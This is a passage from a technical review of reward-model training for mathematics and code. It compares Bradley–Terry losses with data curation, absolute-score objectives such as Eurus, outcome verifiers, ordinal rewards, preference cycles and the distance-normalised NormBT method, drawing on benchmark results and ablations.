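4. For each gold pair, they look for similar pairs in the unverified pool. They take eight if the reward model ranks the gold pair wrongly. Otherwise they take 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A barely correct prediction with p = 0.57 brings in four new pairs, and a confident one with p = 0.95 brings in one.
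5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and a vote decides. The results join the silver set for the next round.

So new labels go mainly to the kinds of pairs that the current reward model gets wrong. If it wrongly scored B above A, the next round would include more pairs like that one.

The second stage uses the first stage's output to filter tens of millions more pairs. The researchers train another reward model on only the gold pairs. They keep a pair if its original label agrees with this gold model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges.

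The version built on Llama 3.1 8B helps show whether the Qwen version's improvement came from the data or from a new base model, because Skywork's 2024 reward model used the same Llama base and the same kind of loss. Liu and colleagues found that the new model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, up from 71.8% for the 2024 model, and 80.0% on JudgeBench, up from 62.0%. On the coding part of JudgeBench, Wang and colleagues had found that the 2024 model scored 50.0% (21 of 42 pairs). The new model scored 78.6% (33 of 42), a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance.

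Better data can therefore bring large gains without changing the loss. But the base model also matters. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, the Qwen3-8B version scored about 10 points lower than the Llama version on RM-Bench, and I don't see an obvious reason for this in the data.

### What the ablations say about quality and quantity

Liu and colleagues ran several ablations, which change or remove one part of a method to measure its effect, on an early mixture of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the curated mixture, were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

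In another experiment, the one most directly relevant to human labels, the same annotators labeled three comparable sets of pairs with different help each time, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
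| The same, with descriptions written by language models | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the annotators relabeled them, the three sets gave scores that differed by up to 0.6 points, so a gain of 0.4 could easily be zero. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the answers, which is how many preference datasets began, therefore added almost nothing here. When the same people had tools for checking the answers, their labels raised the score by 3 points. This is about the most direct test of the view available, although the scores average over many kinds of task, not only mathematics and code.

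Some of that gain may come from the tools, which included strong reasoning models, but they don't seem to be enough alone. In a separate comparison, filtering by language models without human guidance added 0.1 points, and filtering by people added 2.3 over the starting model.

Liu and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the discarded pairs and added them back, and scores rose at every stage. The final Llama model went from 92.8% to 96.0% on RM-Bench. This suggests that the discarded labels were wrong more often than right, at least by the standard of the benchmarks, since swapping purely random labels would have left them random. Liu and colleagues warn, however, that they didn't verify the swapped labels.

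However, most of these mistakes did not come from human labelers. The researchers had put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage, so the much larger second stage had none. The ablations are therefore strong evidence that bad labels hold reward models back, but weaker evidence that human labelers are the main source of them.

### Labels for the quality of reasoning

The remedies described so far aim to make labels follow correctness. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (February 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry loss but compare pairs of reasoning traces (the long working that a model writes before its final response) that both reach the right answer. They argue that a learned reward should measure something other than correctness, because a fixed check can already verify the final answer.

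They judge a trace by four criteria, which cover soundness and directness in both the whole trace and its individual steps. The whole trace should stay on the problem and avoid needless branches and restarts, and each step should be valid and free of repetition. Solutions A and C both reach 46, so a label under this scheme would depend on which gets there more soundly and directly.

A language model first turns each trace into a graph that links every step to the earlier steps it builds on, to make the comparison manageable. DeepSeek-V3.2 then compares summaries of the two graphs to judge their overall structure, and compares the main paths to the answer to judge the quality of the steps. The researchers repeat each comparison with the order reversed and keep only consistent verdicts. This gave 103,000 pairs, which they used to train a scalar reward model from Llama 3.1 8B.

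The reward model matched 88.6% of the held-out labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched fewer, 78.6%, when it judged the raw traces without the graphs, mostly because it declared many ties. The 88.6% measures how well the reward model reproduces DeepSeek's judgments, not whether people or mathematicians would share them.

The result for best-of-N selection is more surprising. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-8B answered 44.7% of problems correctly with one attempt. Accuracy rose to 64.0% when the reward model chose among 16 attempts, even though the reward model had been trained without any wrong answers labeled as wrong. Apparently, orderly traces without repetition are also more often correct. Two of the four criteria reward economy, so part of the gain may come from avoiding the repetitive traces that a policy tends to write when it is stuck.

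Zhang and colleagues also used the score in reinforcement learning, but only to rank right answers. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a right one gets between 0.8 and 1 depending on its trace, so a bad judgment about reasoning can never give 52 a higher reward than 46. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this raised average mathematics scores by 2.0 to 3.8 points for three small policies.

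### Surface cues survive correct labels

The main objection to blaming the labels is that a reward model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct. RewardBench's mathematics pairs are labeled by which answer is correct, but a model trained on similar pairs could reach a very low loss just by looking for boxed results.

Models that explain their verdicts provide some direct evidence of this problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares such models' explanations with human explanations for the same pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation was flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose the right answer. With only two possible verdicts, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. A scalar model writes no explanation, so the same fault in its judgments would go unseen.

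Defenders of the view can reply that the cue is a property of the data, and that changing the data removes it. HelpSteer3-Preference supports this fairly well. The paper trained one reward model on English pairs and another on pairs in other languages, with the same base model and loss, so that only the pairs differed. When both answers were concise, the two models were nearly equally accurate on RM-Bench, at 84.6% and 84.7%. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%.

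The reweighting result in *Patterning in Practice* is consistent with this. It made the reward model much less sensitive to style but barely changed its accuracy in code. Balancing style can stop a model from choosing B for its layout, but the model still has to learn from other pairs that the multiples of 15 need subtracting.

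## The view that relative scores are the wrong target

Even if every label is right and style is balanced across the pairs, a Bradley–Terry model learns only that solution A is better than solution B, because the loss depends only on the difference r_w − r_l. Some researchers think this is the wrong target for mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of the alternatives.

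### What the loss leaves open

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. If A is preferred to B, scores of 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B give a loss of 0.554, and so do scores of −3.8 and −4.1, because the gap is 0.3 in both cases. No score therefore means "correct", and zero is not a boundary between right and wrong. A developer could add 5 to the scores of all answers to one problem and subtract 2 from the scores of all answers to another without changing any preference probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

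Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt often does no harm. Best-of-N selection ranks answers to a single prompt, so the constant can't change the winner. In theory, it doesn't affect reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy either. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The constant multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use this fact to prove that DPO and reinforcement learning on a Bradley–Terry reward have the same optimal policy.

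The shift matters when a developer needs to know whether an answer is good enough. If all of a policy's answers to a problem are wrong, best-of-N selection still returns one of them, whereas a score with a meaningful threshold might let the system abstain. The same problem arises when a developer wants to keep only correct solutions for later training, or to decide which of two problems needs more attempts. Both tasks require comparing scores across prompts, but the loss compares only answers to the same prompt.

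Even for answers to the same problem, scores can drift apart if the training pairs don't connect them. Suppose the data pair A with B, and solution C with a solution that guesses 30. The model could score the first pair 1.2 and 0.9, and the second −3.8 and −4.1. It would rank both pairs correctly while scoring the wrong B far above the right C, and the loss would not penalize this mistake. Pairing every right solution with every wrong one would prevent it, but 16 samples, half of them right, make 64 such pairs. Although the loss itself doesn't limit the drift, sharing the network's weights across all answers probably does in practice.

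### Gaps without a limit

When a pair consists of a correct and an incorrect answer, the outcome is certain, since the correct answer, 46, always beats the incorrect one, 52. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only when the gap between the scores is infinite, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.049 at a gap of 3 and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the same thing happens with human preferences when each pair has few labels. If 80% of people prefer one answer, the correct gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But three labels will all agree 52% of the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. When all the labels for a pair agree, the best fit is an infinite gap. The formula for the best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

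Explicit reward models mostly avoid this problem because they underfit. Regularization or a short training run keeps their scores well short of extreme values, which partly limits the policy too. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be worse there. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), penalizes the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target, which is 0.5 in the units of DPO's reward. If a pair's gap had already reached 2, training would therefore shrink it. However, IPO still uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so it limits the gap without giving any score an absolute meaning.

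If A is certainly better than B, an infinite score gap between them isn't really a ranking error. But the model will tie the growing gap to whatever feature separates its training pairs, and if that feature is a boxed result, it will score responses that have one much higher.

### Two right answers

Solutions A and C are both right, so labeling either one the winner would be incorrect. If the developer picks a winner at random, training on that single label still pushes the two scores apart. If annotators decide, they will choose by clarity or layout, and the model will learn a score gap unrelated to correctness. If the developer uses only pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution, A is never compared with C, and no term in the loss penalizes a gap between their scores.

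A simple fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side. The loss for A and C becomes −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), where d is the difference between their scores. This loss is lowest at d = 0, so training pushes their scores toward each other.

Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model also gives ties a probability. The three outcomes have probabilities proportional to exp(d/2) for a win, exp(−d/2) for a loss and ν for a tie, where ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, the outcomes are equally likely when the scores are equal, and a lead of 3 reduces the chance of a tie to about 18%. Training on a labeled tie again pulls the scores together. But B and the guess of 30 are also a tie, since both are wrong. The model can learn that two answers are equally good without learning whether they are right, because its probabilities still depend only on d.

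Unequal scores for right answers can harm reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average score. Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 5, A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.9, so that both right answers beat the wrong one. A policy that always writes A scores 1.2. A policy that attempts the shortcut in C, but writes B half the time, scores 2.95 on average. Training would favor the second policy, even though it is right half as often.

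*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a related example in which the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. Three answers have scores of 0, log 2 and log 9, and a constraint forces the policy to write the worst answer twice as often as the best one. Mixing the worst and best answers gives a higher average score (0.73) than always writing the middle one (0.69), yet the middle answer beats that mixture slightly more than half the time. Maximizing the average score and maximizing the probability of winning can therefore favor different policies, even when the model has no error. If the reward is instead the probability that an answer is correct, its average is the expected share of correct answers.

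### UltraInteract and the failure of DPO

The best-known attempt to add an absolute term to the loss is the Eurus project by Yuan and colleagues (2024). They first built UltraInteract, a dataset of about 86,000 mathematics, coding and logic problems with 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect responses. They chose problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve and whose answers were known.

For each problem, a language model breaks the task into parts and writes a solution in text or Python. An interpreter runs the code, and the system reports whether the result matches the known answer. If the solution is wrong, GPT-4 reads it alongside the known answer and writes a critique, and the first model tries again, up to five turns in all. On the divisibility problem, the first turn might give 52, the critique might include a question about multiples of 15, and the second turn might give 46. The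 researchers collect a right and a wrong solution at each turn, so one problem yields a small tree of pairs.

They removed code with syntax errors so that a reward model couldn't use the errors as a shortcut, but it might still learn to recognize the style of stronger language models. The two solutions in a pair come from different language models where possible, and for hard problems the researchers tried stronger and stronger models until one succeeded, so the correct solution may come from the stronger model more often than not.

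The researchers then used the pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter model further with DPO, KTO or NCA. The model had already learned by imitating correct solutions. DPO depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, while KTO and NCA also depend on the size of each reward.

| Training (accuracy, %) | Average of 12 tests | MATH | LeetCode | Mathematics over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
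| Imitation only | 46.5 | 32.6 | 20.0 | 28.4 |
| Then DPO | 44.5 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Then KTO | 48.8 | 33.2 | 18.9 | 43.6 |
| Then NCA | 48.1 | 34.2 | 14.4 | 38.7 |

DPO lowered the average score, with the largest drop in programming. DPO, KTO and NCA all improved results on problems that allow several turns, probably because the imitation stage had used no multi-turn data. With a 70-billion-parameter model, DPO failed outright as the rewards fell toward minus infinity, while KTO raised the average from 57.1% to 58.4% and NCA raised it to 59.0%.

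Yuan and colleagues plotted the implicit rewards for solutions during training with DPO, KTO and NCA. Rewards for wrong solutions fell under all three methods. Rewards for correct solutions rose under KTO and NCA but fell below zero under DPO, though more slowly than those for wrong solutions.

DPO's reward is β times a log ratio of probabilities, so a negative reward means the policy is less likely to write the solution than it was before training. Suppose β = 0.1, A has a reward of −0.38 and B has a reward of −0.68. The gap is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554, the same as for two positive rewards 0.3 apart. But A is now about 45 times less likely than under the reference model, and B about 900 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other texts, which the loss does not require to be correct.

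Yuan and colleagues suggest that this matters more for reasoning than for chat. A chat prompt has many acceptable answers, so probability taken from one may well go to another. That is less likely for a mathematics problem, which has far fewer right solutions than wrong ones.

### The added term in the Eurus reward model

From this finding, Yuan and colleagues designed a new loss for their reward model. On UltraInteract pairs they add two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss:

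−log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l).

The first term is small when the right solution's score is well above zero, and the second is small when the wrong solution's score is well below zero. For scores of 1.2 and 0.9, the terms are 0.263 and 1.241, which total 1.504. For −3.8 and −4.1, they are 3.822 and 0.016, which total 3.839. The Bradley–Terry part is 0.554 in both cases, so the full losses are 2.059 and 4.393. Among all pairs of scores with a gap of 0.3, the total is lowest at 0.15 and −0.15.

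The two parts of the loss also change the scores differently. The Bradley–Terry part always raises one score and lowers the other with gradients of equal size, which is 0.43 when A scores −3.8 and B scores −4.1. At those scores, the added term raises A with a gradient of size 0.98 but lowers B with one of only 0.02, because B's score is already low, as it should be.

The researchers trained the reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, on 460,000 UltraInteract pairs, 340,000 general preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, and 3,000 safety pairs. They applied only the Bradley–Terry loss to the general and safety pairs, since a preferred chat answer isn't correct in any absolute sense. To test the new objective, they removed each of its parts in turn. The table shows the effect on three sections of RewardBench and on the mathematics section of AutoJ, a benchmark of human judgments.

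| Loss (accuracy, %) | Reasoning | Difficult chat | Safety | AutoJ mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 87.0 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 62.5 |
| Without the added term | 77.5 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 59.7 |
| Without the Bradley–Terry term | 84.2 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 66.7 |

The reasoning column supports the view. Removing the added term lowered the score by 9.5 points, while removing the Bradley–Terry term lowered it by 2.8. The AutoJ column also supports it, since the version without the Bradley–Terry term did best, but the percentages are consistent with a set of just 72 pairs, so the gap between the best and worst versions is only five pairs.

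The other ablations give some reason for caution. Removing the 3,000 safety pairs, fewer than 1 in 200 of the total, lowered the reasoning score by 5.3 points, to 81.7%. Safety pairs have no obvious bearing on mathematics, so part of that drop may be variation between training runs. Removing UltraFeedback as well lowered the score by another 8.3 points, to 73.4%, so the general chat pairs contributed nearly as much to it as the added term did. A model can also succeed on RewardBench's reasoning pairs by recognizing format, so these results can't show whether the added term made the model better at detecting errors or only at using format cues.

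The explanation is less well supported than the accuracy figures. Yuan and colleagues inferred it from a comparison of three policy-training methods, in which KTO ranked first, NCA second and DPO last on both the final rewards of correct solutions and average test scores. Two rankings of three methods would match by chance one time in six, and these methods differ in more than how they treat absolute rewards. At 70 billion parameters, NCA did slightly better than KTO.

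The finding about policies also doesn't directly justify the remedy for reward models. In DPO, low rewards for both solutions are harmful in themselves, because they mean that the policy rarely writes the right one. In a separate reward model, scores of −3.8 for A and −4.1 for B rank the two solutions as well as higher scores in the same order would. RewardBench measures only such rankings, so the gain of 9.5 points can't come from the absolute scale itself. The added term must have changed what the model learned about solutions. The term may, in effect, compare each solution with right and wrong solutions to every other problem, because they all share one boundary at zero, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

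### Outcome verifiers

The added term is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier that labels each solution as right or wrong. Such classifiers, called outcome verifiers, have long been in use, and they don't need paired solutions for training. A and C are labeled 1, B is labeled 0, and the model outputs the probability that a solution is correct.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and trained an early verifier of this kind at OpenAI:

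1. They trained a language model, the generator, for two passes over about 7,500 word problems with written solutions. Longer training made its solutions less varied.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a check of the final answer labeled each one.
3. A second language model trained for one pass on these labels. It also kept practicing ordinary text prediction, which made it a better verifier.
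4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions and the verifier chose the one with the highest score.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on the squared difference between its output and the label, though later work often describes outcome verifiers as trained with cross-entropy. Cobbe and colleagues found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. Both losses are lowest on average when the output equals the true probability of correctness.

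With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. With a small training set the verifier didn't help, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to it memorizing the right answers before learning to recognize correct reasoning. Accuracy also fell when the verifier had to choose among more than about 400 solutions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores highly. These results show that verifiers were useful, but the researchers compared them with a policy that had no reward model, not with a Bradley–Terry model.

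A verifier trained on absolute labels can lower its loss by learning which problems are easy, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same problem. Suppose the generator solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A verifier that only distinguishes these two kinds of problem, and gives every answer to a problem the same score, lowers its cross-entropy from 0.693 to 0.325, more than half of the possible improvement. A Bradley–Terry loss avoids this because anything that depends on the problem alone cancels out, so the verifier can lower the loss only by telling the answers apart. The Eurus loss also avoids it, because its data contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem.

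A probability of correctness is also partly relative, because it depends on the model that generated the training solutions. An output of 0.9 means that about 90% of similar solutions from that generator were right. Another policy might write solutions that look just as good but are wrong more often, which would make 0.9 too high. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, and they suspect that it relied on coarse cues to tell that generator's solutions apart.

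### Ratings and ordinal scores

Regression extends the same idea to more than two levels. Annotators rate each answer on a fixed scale, and the model minimizes the squared difference between its score and the rating. If A and C have a rating of 4 and B has a 1, scores of 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B give a total error of 7.85, while −3.8 and −4.1 give 86.85. Each answer's target score is finite, and two right answers can have the same target. However, annotators must use the scale consistently, which people find harder than choosing between two answers. This hardly matters for problems with a known answer, because a check against that answer can supply the rating, but the model is then just an outcome verifier.

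*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to get an absolute scale mainly from preference pairs. Its model rates each answer from 1 to 9, and the method reads the probability the model gives to each of the nine digits. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's:

P(A beats B) = Σ_s p_A(s) Σ_{t<s} p_B(t).

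Suppose the model gives A an 8 or a 5 with equal probability, and B a 6 or a 3. An 8 beats both of B's ratings, and a 5 beats only the 3, so A wins with probability 0.75. The loss is the negative logarithm of this, 0.288. The method ranks answers by their average rating, which is 6.5 for A and 4.5 for B. Training pushes preferred answers toward 9 and rejected ones toward 1, so the scores can't grow without limit.

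This objective still doesn't fix the scale. If both distributions moved up by one, A would still win with probability 0.75. The paper therefore labels some answers good, normal or bad, and assigns these labels the ratings 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3. For a good A and a bad B, the basic version of the objective is the probability that A's rating is between 7 and 9 and B's is between 1 and 3. In the example this is 0.25, so the loss rises to 1.386, then falls as A's ratings move up and B's move down. But the basic version doesn't reward a 9 more than a 7. The final method counts some further combinations of ratings, which again pushes ratings toward the ends of the scale. A preference between two good answers, A and C, can still separate their ratings, but only within the range from 7 to 9.

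For the 32-billion-parameter model, the quality labels raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and from 73.2% to 76.8% on its MATH questions. On RewardBench, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggests that its quality labels, which came from a language model with light human correction, were reliable for questions with checkable answers and noisier elsewhere. (Replacing the ordinal loss with a Bradley–Terry loss on the same base model cost 1.1 to 2.1 points.)

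The larger benefit was in calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which a developer needs to set a threshold. With the quality labels, the average mismatch on RewardBench fell from 10.6 points to 5.2. The paper also shows the final model scoring 100 excellent answers mostly between 7 and 9, and 100 poor ones mostly between 1 and 3, but experts had picked these answers as clear cases. Solution B is fluent and nearly right, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would score it.

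### Preferences that run in a circle

A more radical objection is that no single score, absolute or relative, can represent some preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters, each of whom has a consistent ranking of three answers:

| Rater | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Two of three raters prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can match all three preferences, because each answer would have to score higher than itself. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, when the actual rate is 67%.

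When no score fits the preferences, the fitted scores also depend on which answers were in the training data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit reproduces only an answer's average win rate against the answers in the sample. They propose training a preference model that takes two answers together as input, then searching for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, and in this example it produces each of the three answers a third of the time.

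*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. Correctness alone can't produce a cycle, because any three solutions include at least two that are both right or both wrong, and those two tie. A score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong therefore represents the whole ordering. If programs are compared by how many tests they pass, that count also represents the whole ordering and rules out cycles.

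Cycles can return when a developer cares about more than correctness. Three working programs might each be faster than the next on two inputs out of three, in the same pattern as the raters above. Human labels on a mathematics problem could also form a cycle, if judges choose A over B for its extra step, B over C for its familiar method, and C over A for its brevity. But choosing B over C is a mistake, and a model that represented the cycle faithfully would reproduce it, so better labels would help more than a richer model of preferences.

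A model that reads two answers together may still do better on mathematics for a different reason. Like a labeler who sees both answers, it can compare A with B line by line, which makes the missing subtraction easy to find.

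## The view that the loss neglects nearly identical answers

Solutions A and B differ by one subtraction, so a reward model is likely to give them similar hidden states. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that the Bradley–Terry loss therefore updates the model too little on such pairs, even when the model ranks them wrongly. In their view, the labels can be right and relative scores can be a reasonable target, but the model still learns mainly from pairs of very different answers because those pairs change its weights much more.

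### Why similar hidden states produce small updates

The score W·h + b is a linear function of the hidden state h, so b cancels in the difference between two scores:

d = r_w − r_l = W·(h_w − h_l).

The gradient of the loss determines how far a pair moves each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is the derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d, which is σ(d) − 1, times the derivative of d with respect to W, which is h_w − h_l. Its length is therefore

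|σ(d) − 1| · ‖h_w − h_l‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, 1 − σ(d). The second is the distance between the two hidden states, which Xie and colleagues call the representation distance. This distance doesn't depend on whether the ranking is right.

Suppose the model misranks two pairs by the same amount, d = −0.5, so the prediction error is 0.622 for both. One pair is A and B, which are a distance of 2 apart. The other is a refusal of a dangerous request and an answer that complies with it, which are a distance of 20 apart. The score-layer gradients are 1.245 and 12.45, so the safety pair has ten times as much influence on W.

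The effect on the rankings is even more uneven. One step of plain gradient descent on W changes a pair's score difference by the learning rate times the prediction error times the square of the distance. The change is 2.49 times the learning rate for A and B, and 249 times the learning rate for the safety pair.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a related account, in which a scalar reward model's training depends mainly on an answer's hidden representation, while a DPO-style model is more sensitive to the particular tokens. If A and B have similar representations, raising A's score also tends to raise B's, so the parts of the update that raise A's score and lower B's nearly cancel.

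### The rest of the network

The score layer has only a few thousand weights, and the network below it has billions. For those, the gradient depends on how each hidden state responds to a small change in each weight. Xie and colleagues assume that two answers with similar hidden states also respond similarly, with the difference in response at most L times the distance. The length of the whole gradient is then at most

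|σ(d) − 1| · ‖h_w − h_l‖ · √(1 + L²‖W‖²).

This is only an upper bound. It limits how much a close pair can change the model, but it doesn't guarantee that a distant pair changes it a lot.

The smoothness assumption can also fail. For example, suppose a network with weights u and v computes h = ux + vy. If u = v, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same h, but h depends only on u for the first input and only on v for the second. Training can therefore separate the two inputs even though the distance between their values of h is initially zero.

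The evidence for the rest of the network is therefore empirical. Xie and colleagues compared the distance with the length of the full gradient of d, which leaves out the prediction error. The correlation was 0.93 for Google's Gemma 2B. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of training and later rose to 0.93. Distance is a good guide to update size in these two models, though a weaker one for Llama early in training.

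### Which pairs are close together

On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and gradient of the four categories. Chat and safety pairs were much farther apart. Xie and colleagues also grouped pairs by score difference, so that the prediction error was nearly constant within each group, and found that the gradient still grew with distance.

Some of the close pairs differ by only a character or two. In one, both programs convert grade averages into letters, but the wrong one returns "E+" instead of "E" for the lowest grade. In another, the programs look for the largest prime factor of n, and the wrong one checks whether n is prime where it should check the candidate factor.

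All three close pairs that the paper prints in full are programs. This is probably because RewardBench's mathematics pairs contrast human and GPT-4 solutions, which differ in style throughout. The low average for reasoning may therefore come mostly from code.

### How NormBT changes the weights

The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by a weight:

weight = running mean distance / this pair's distance.

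The running mean combines 90% of its previous value with 10% of the current batch's mean distance. If the running mean is 11, the weight is 5.5 for A and B and 0.55 for the safety pair, and both score-layer gradients become 6.85. Training treats the weight as a constant because otherwise the model could lower its loss by moving hidden states apart, without ranking anything better. The model already computes the hidden states, so the method adds almost no computation.

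Even when the gradients are equal, the score differences of the two pairs change by different amounts. With these weights, one step on the score layer changes the score difference by 13.7 times the learning rate for A and B and by 137 times the learning rate for the safety pair. NormBT reduces the ratio between the two changes from 100 to 10.

Xie and colleagues trained both base models on two sets of 80,000 preference pairs, one from the broad Unified-Feedback collection and one curated by Skywork. They tuned the learning rate for the ordinary loss, so a badly chosen rate shouldn't explain the difference.

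| Base model | Training pairs | Bradley–Terry loss (RewardBench reasoning, %) | NormBT (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 5.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 5.23 |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 7.55 |

Scores in the other three categories changed by −2.2 to +2.5 points, so the gains are largest where the theory predicts. Among the pairs that only one of the two Gemma models ranked correctly, NormBT's advantage was also clearest at small distances.

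However, results vary fairly widely by chance between runs. With five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, NormBT raised the reasoning score from 65.34% to 70.50%, a gain of 5.16 ± 2.13 points. If ±2.13 is a standard error, the gain is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

### Margins, label smoothing and other alternatives

Other changes to the loss alter the prediction error but not the distance. One subtracts a margin m, the difference between the two answers' ratings, from the score difference. If A is rated 4 and B is rated 1, m is 3 and the loss becomes −log σ(r_w − r_l − m). If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.9, the margin raises the prediction error from 0.43 to 0.94, and the error stays above one half until A's score leads B's by 3. A second version multiplies the whole loss by m instead.

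Label smoothing, at its usual setting of 0.1, lowers the target probability that the preferred answer wins from 100% to 90%, so the first factor becomes |σ(d) − 0.9|. This factor falls from 0.622 to 0.522 for both misranked pairs, so the safety pair still has ten times the influence.

These are the reasoning scores for Gemma 2B trained on Unified-Feedback:

| Training method | RewardBench reasoning (%) |
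|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 75.41 |
| Margin subtracted from the score difference | 72.98 |
| Margin used as a weight | 78.09 |
| Label smoothing | 72.28 |
| Gradient clipping | 77.96 |
| Layer normalization before the score | 73.22 |
| NormBT | 80.71 |
| NormBT with cosine similarity | 75.37 |
| NormBT with hidden states averaged over tokens | 70.97 |
| NormBT without the running mean | 65.04 |

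The subtracted margin also lowered the score with Llama, from 71.70% to 69.97%. Xie and colleagues suspect that noisy ratings are the cause. Subtle errors pose a further problem. A rater who overlooks the missing subtraction will give A and B similar ratings, so the margin will be small for a pair that needs more weight.

Using the margin as a weight raised the reasoning score for both base models but did little for the average over all categories. Label smoothing lowered Gemma's score and raised Llama's slightly, to 72.52%. Adding NormBT to label smoothing brought Gemma to 80.96%, which fits the claim that NormBT addresses something the older methods miss.

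Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update to the whole model, gave almost half of NormBT's gain. It can't rebalance pairs within a batch, so part of NormBT's benefit may come from avoiding unusually large updates.

The fall to 65.04% without the running mean is harder to interpret. That version divides by the distance alone. With a mean distance of 11, its weights are one-eleventh the size of NormBT's, and they shrink further if distances grow during training. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to this drift in scale. But shrinking every weight is much the same as lowering the learning rate, and they don't report retuning the rate for this version. The model may therefore have learned too little.

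### Smaller gains on harder tests

RewardBench's reasoning pairs have known flaws, including format cues, so results on other benchmarks matter more. Xie and colleagues compared one NormBT model with its ordinary counterpart on three other benchmarks. On RM-Bench, the overall score rose from 57.87% to 58.98% and the mathematics score from 54.04% to 55.81%. The code score stayed at chance level, going from 50.19% to 50.05%.

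The code result is a problem for the view because the view's best examples came from code. The results may differ partly because the printed RewardBench examples are small edits of a single program, while RM-Bench pairs two separately sampled solutions. NormBT may have made the reward model better at detecting a changed character but not at judging whether a program works.

The improvement was larger on RewardBench 2, where the average rose from 30.08% to 34.17%, but neither score is far above the benchmark's usual chance level of 25%. The largest gain was 8.1 points, in following precise instructions, while mathematics gained 2.7 points. On Preference Proxy Evaluations, the average rose by half a point, and the score on programming questions barely changed (56.07% to 56.09%).

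NormBT also did better in best-of-N selection, with up to 402 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection scored the selected answers. The result shows that NormBT's choices agree better with a larger model trained on similar data, which is weaker evidence than a count of correct answers.

### Hidden states that spread apart

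In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) derived the same score-layer formula seven months before the first version of *When Distance Distracts*. They were investigating why reward models become more accurate on familiar data without improving on new prompts or on answers from unfamiliar language models.

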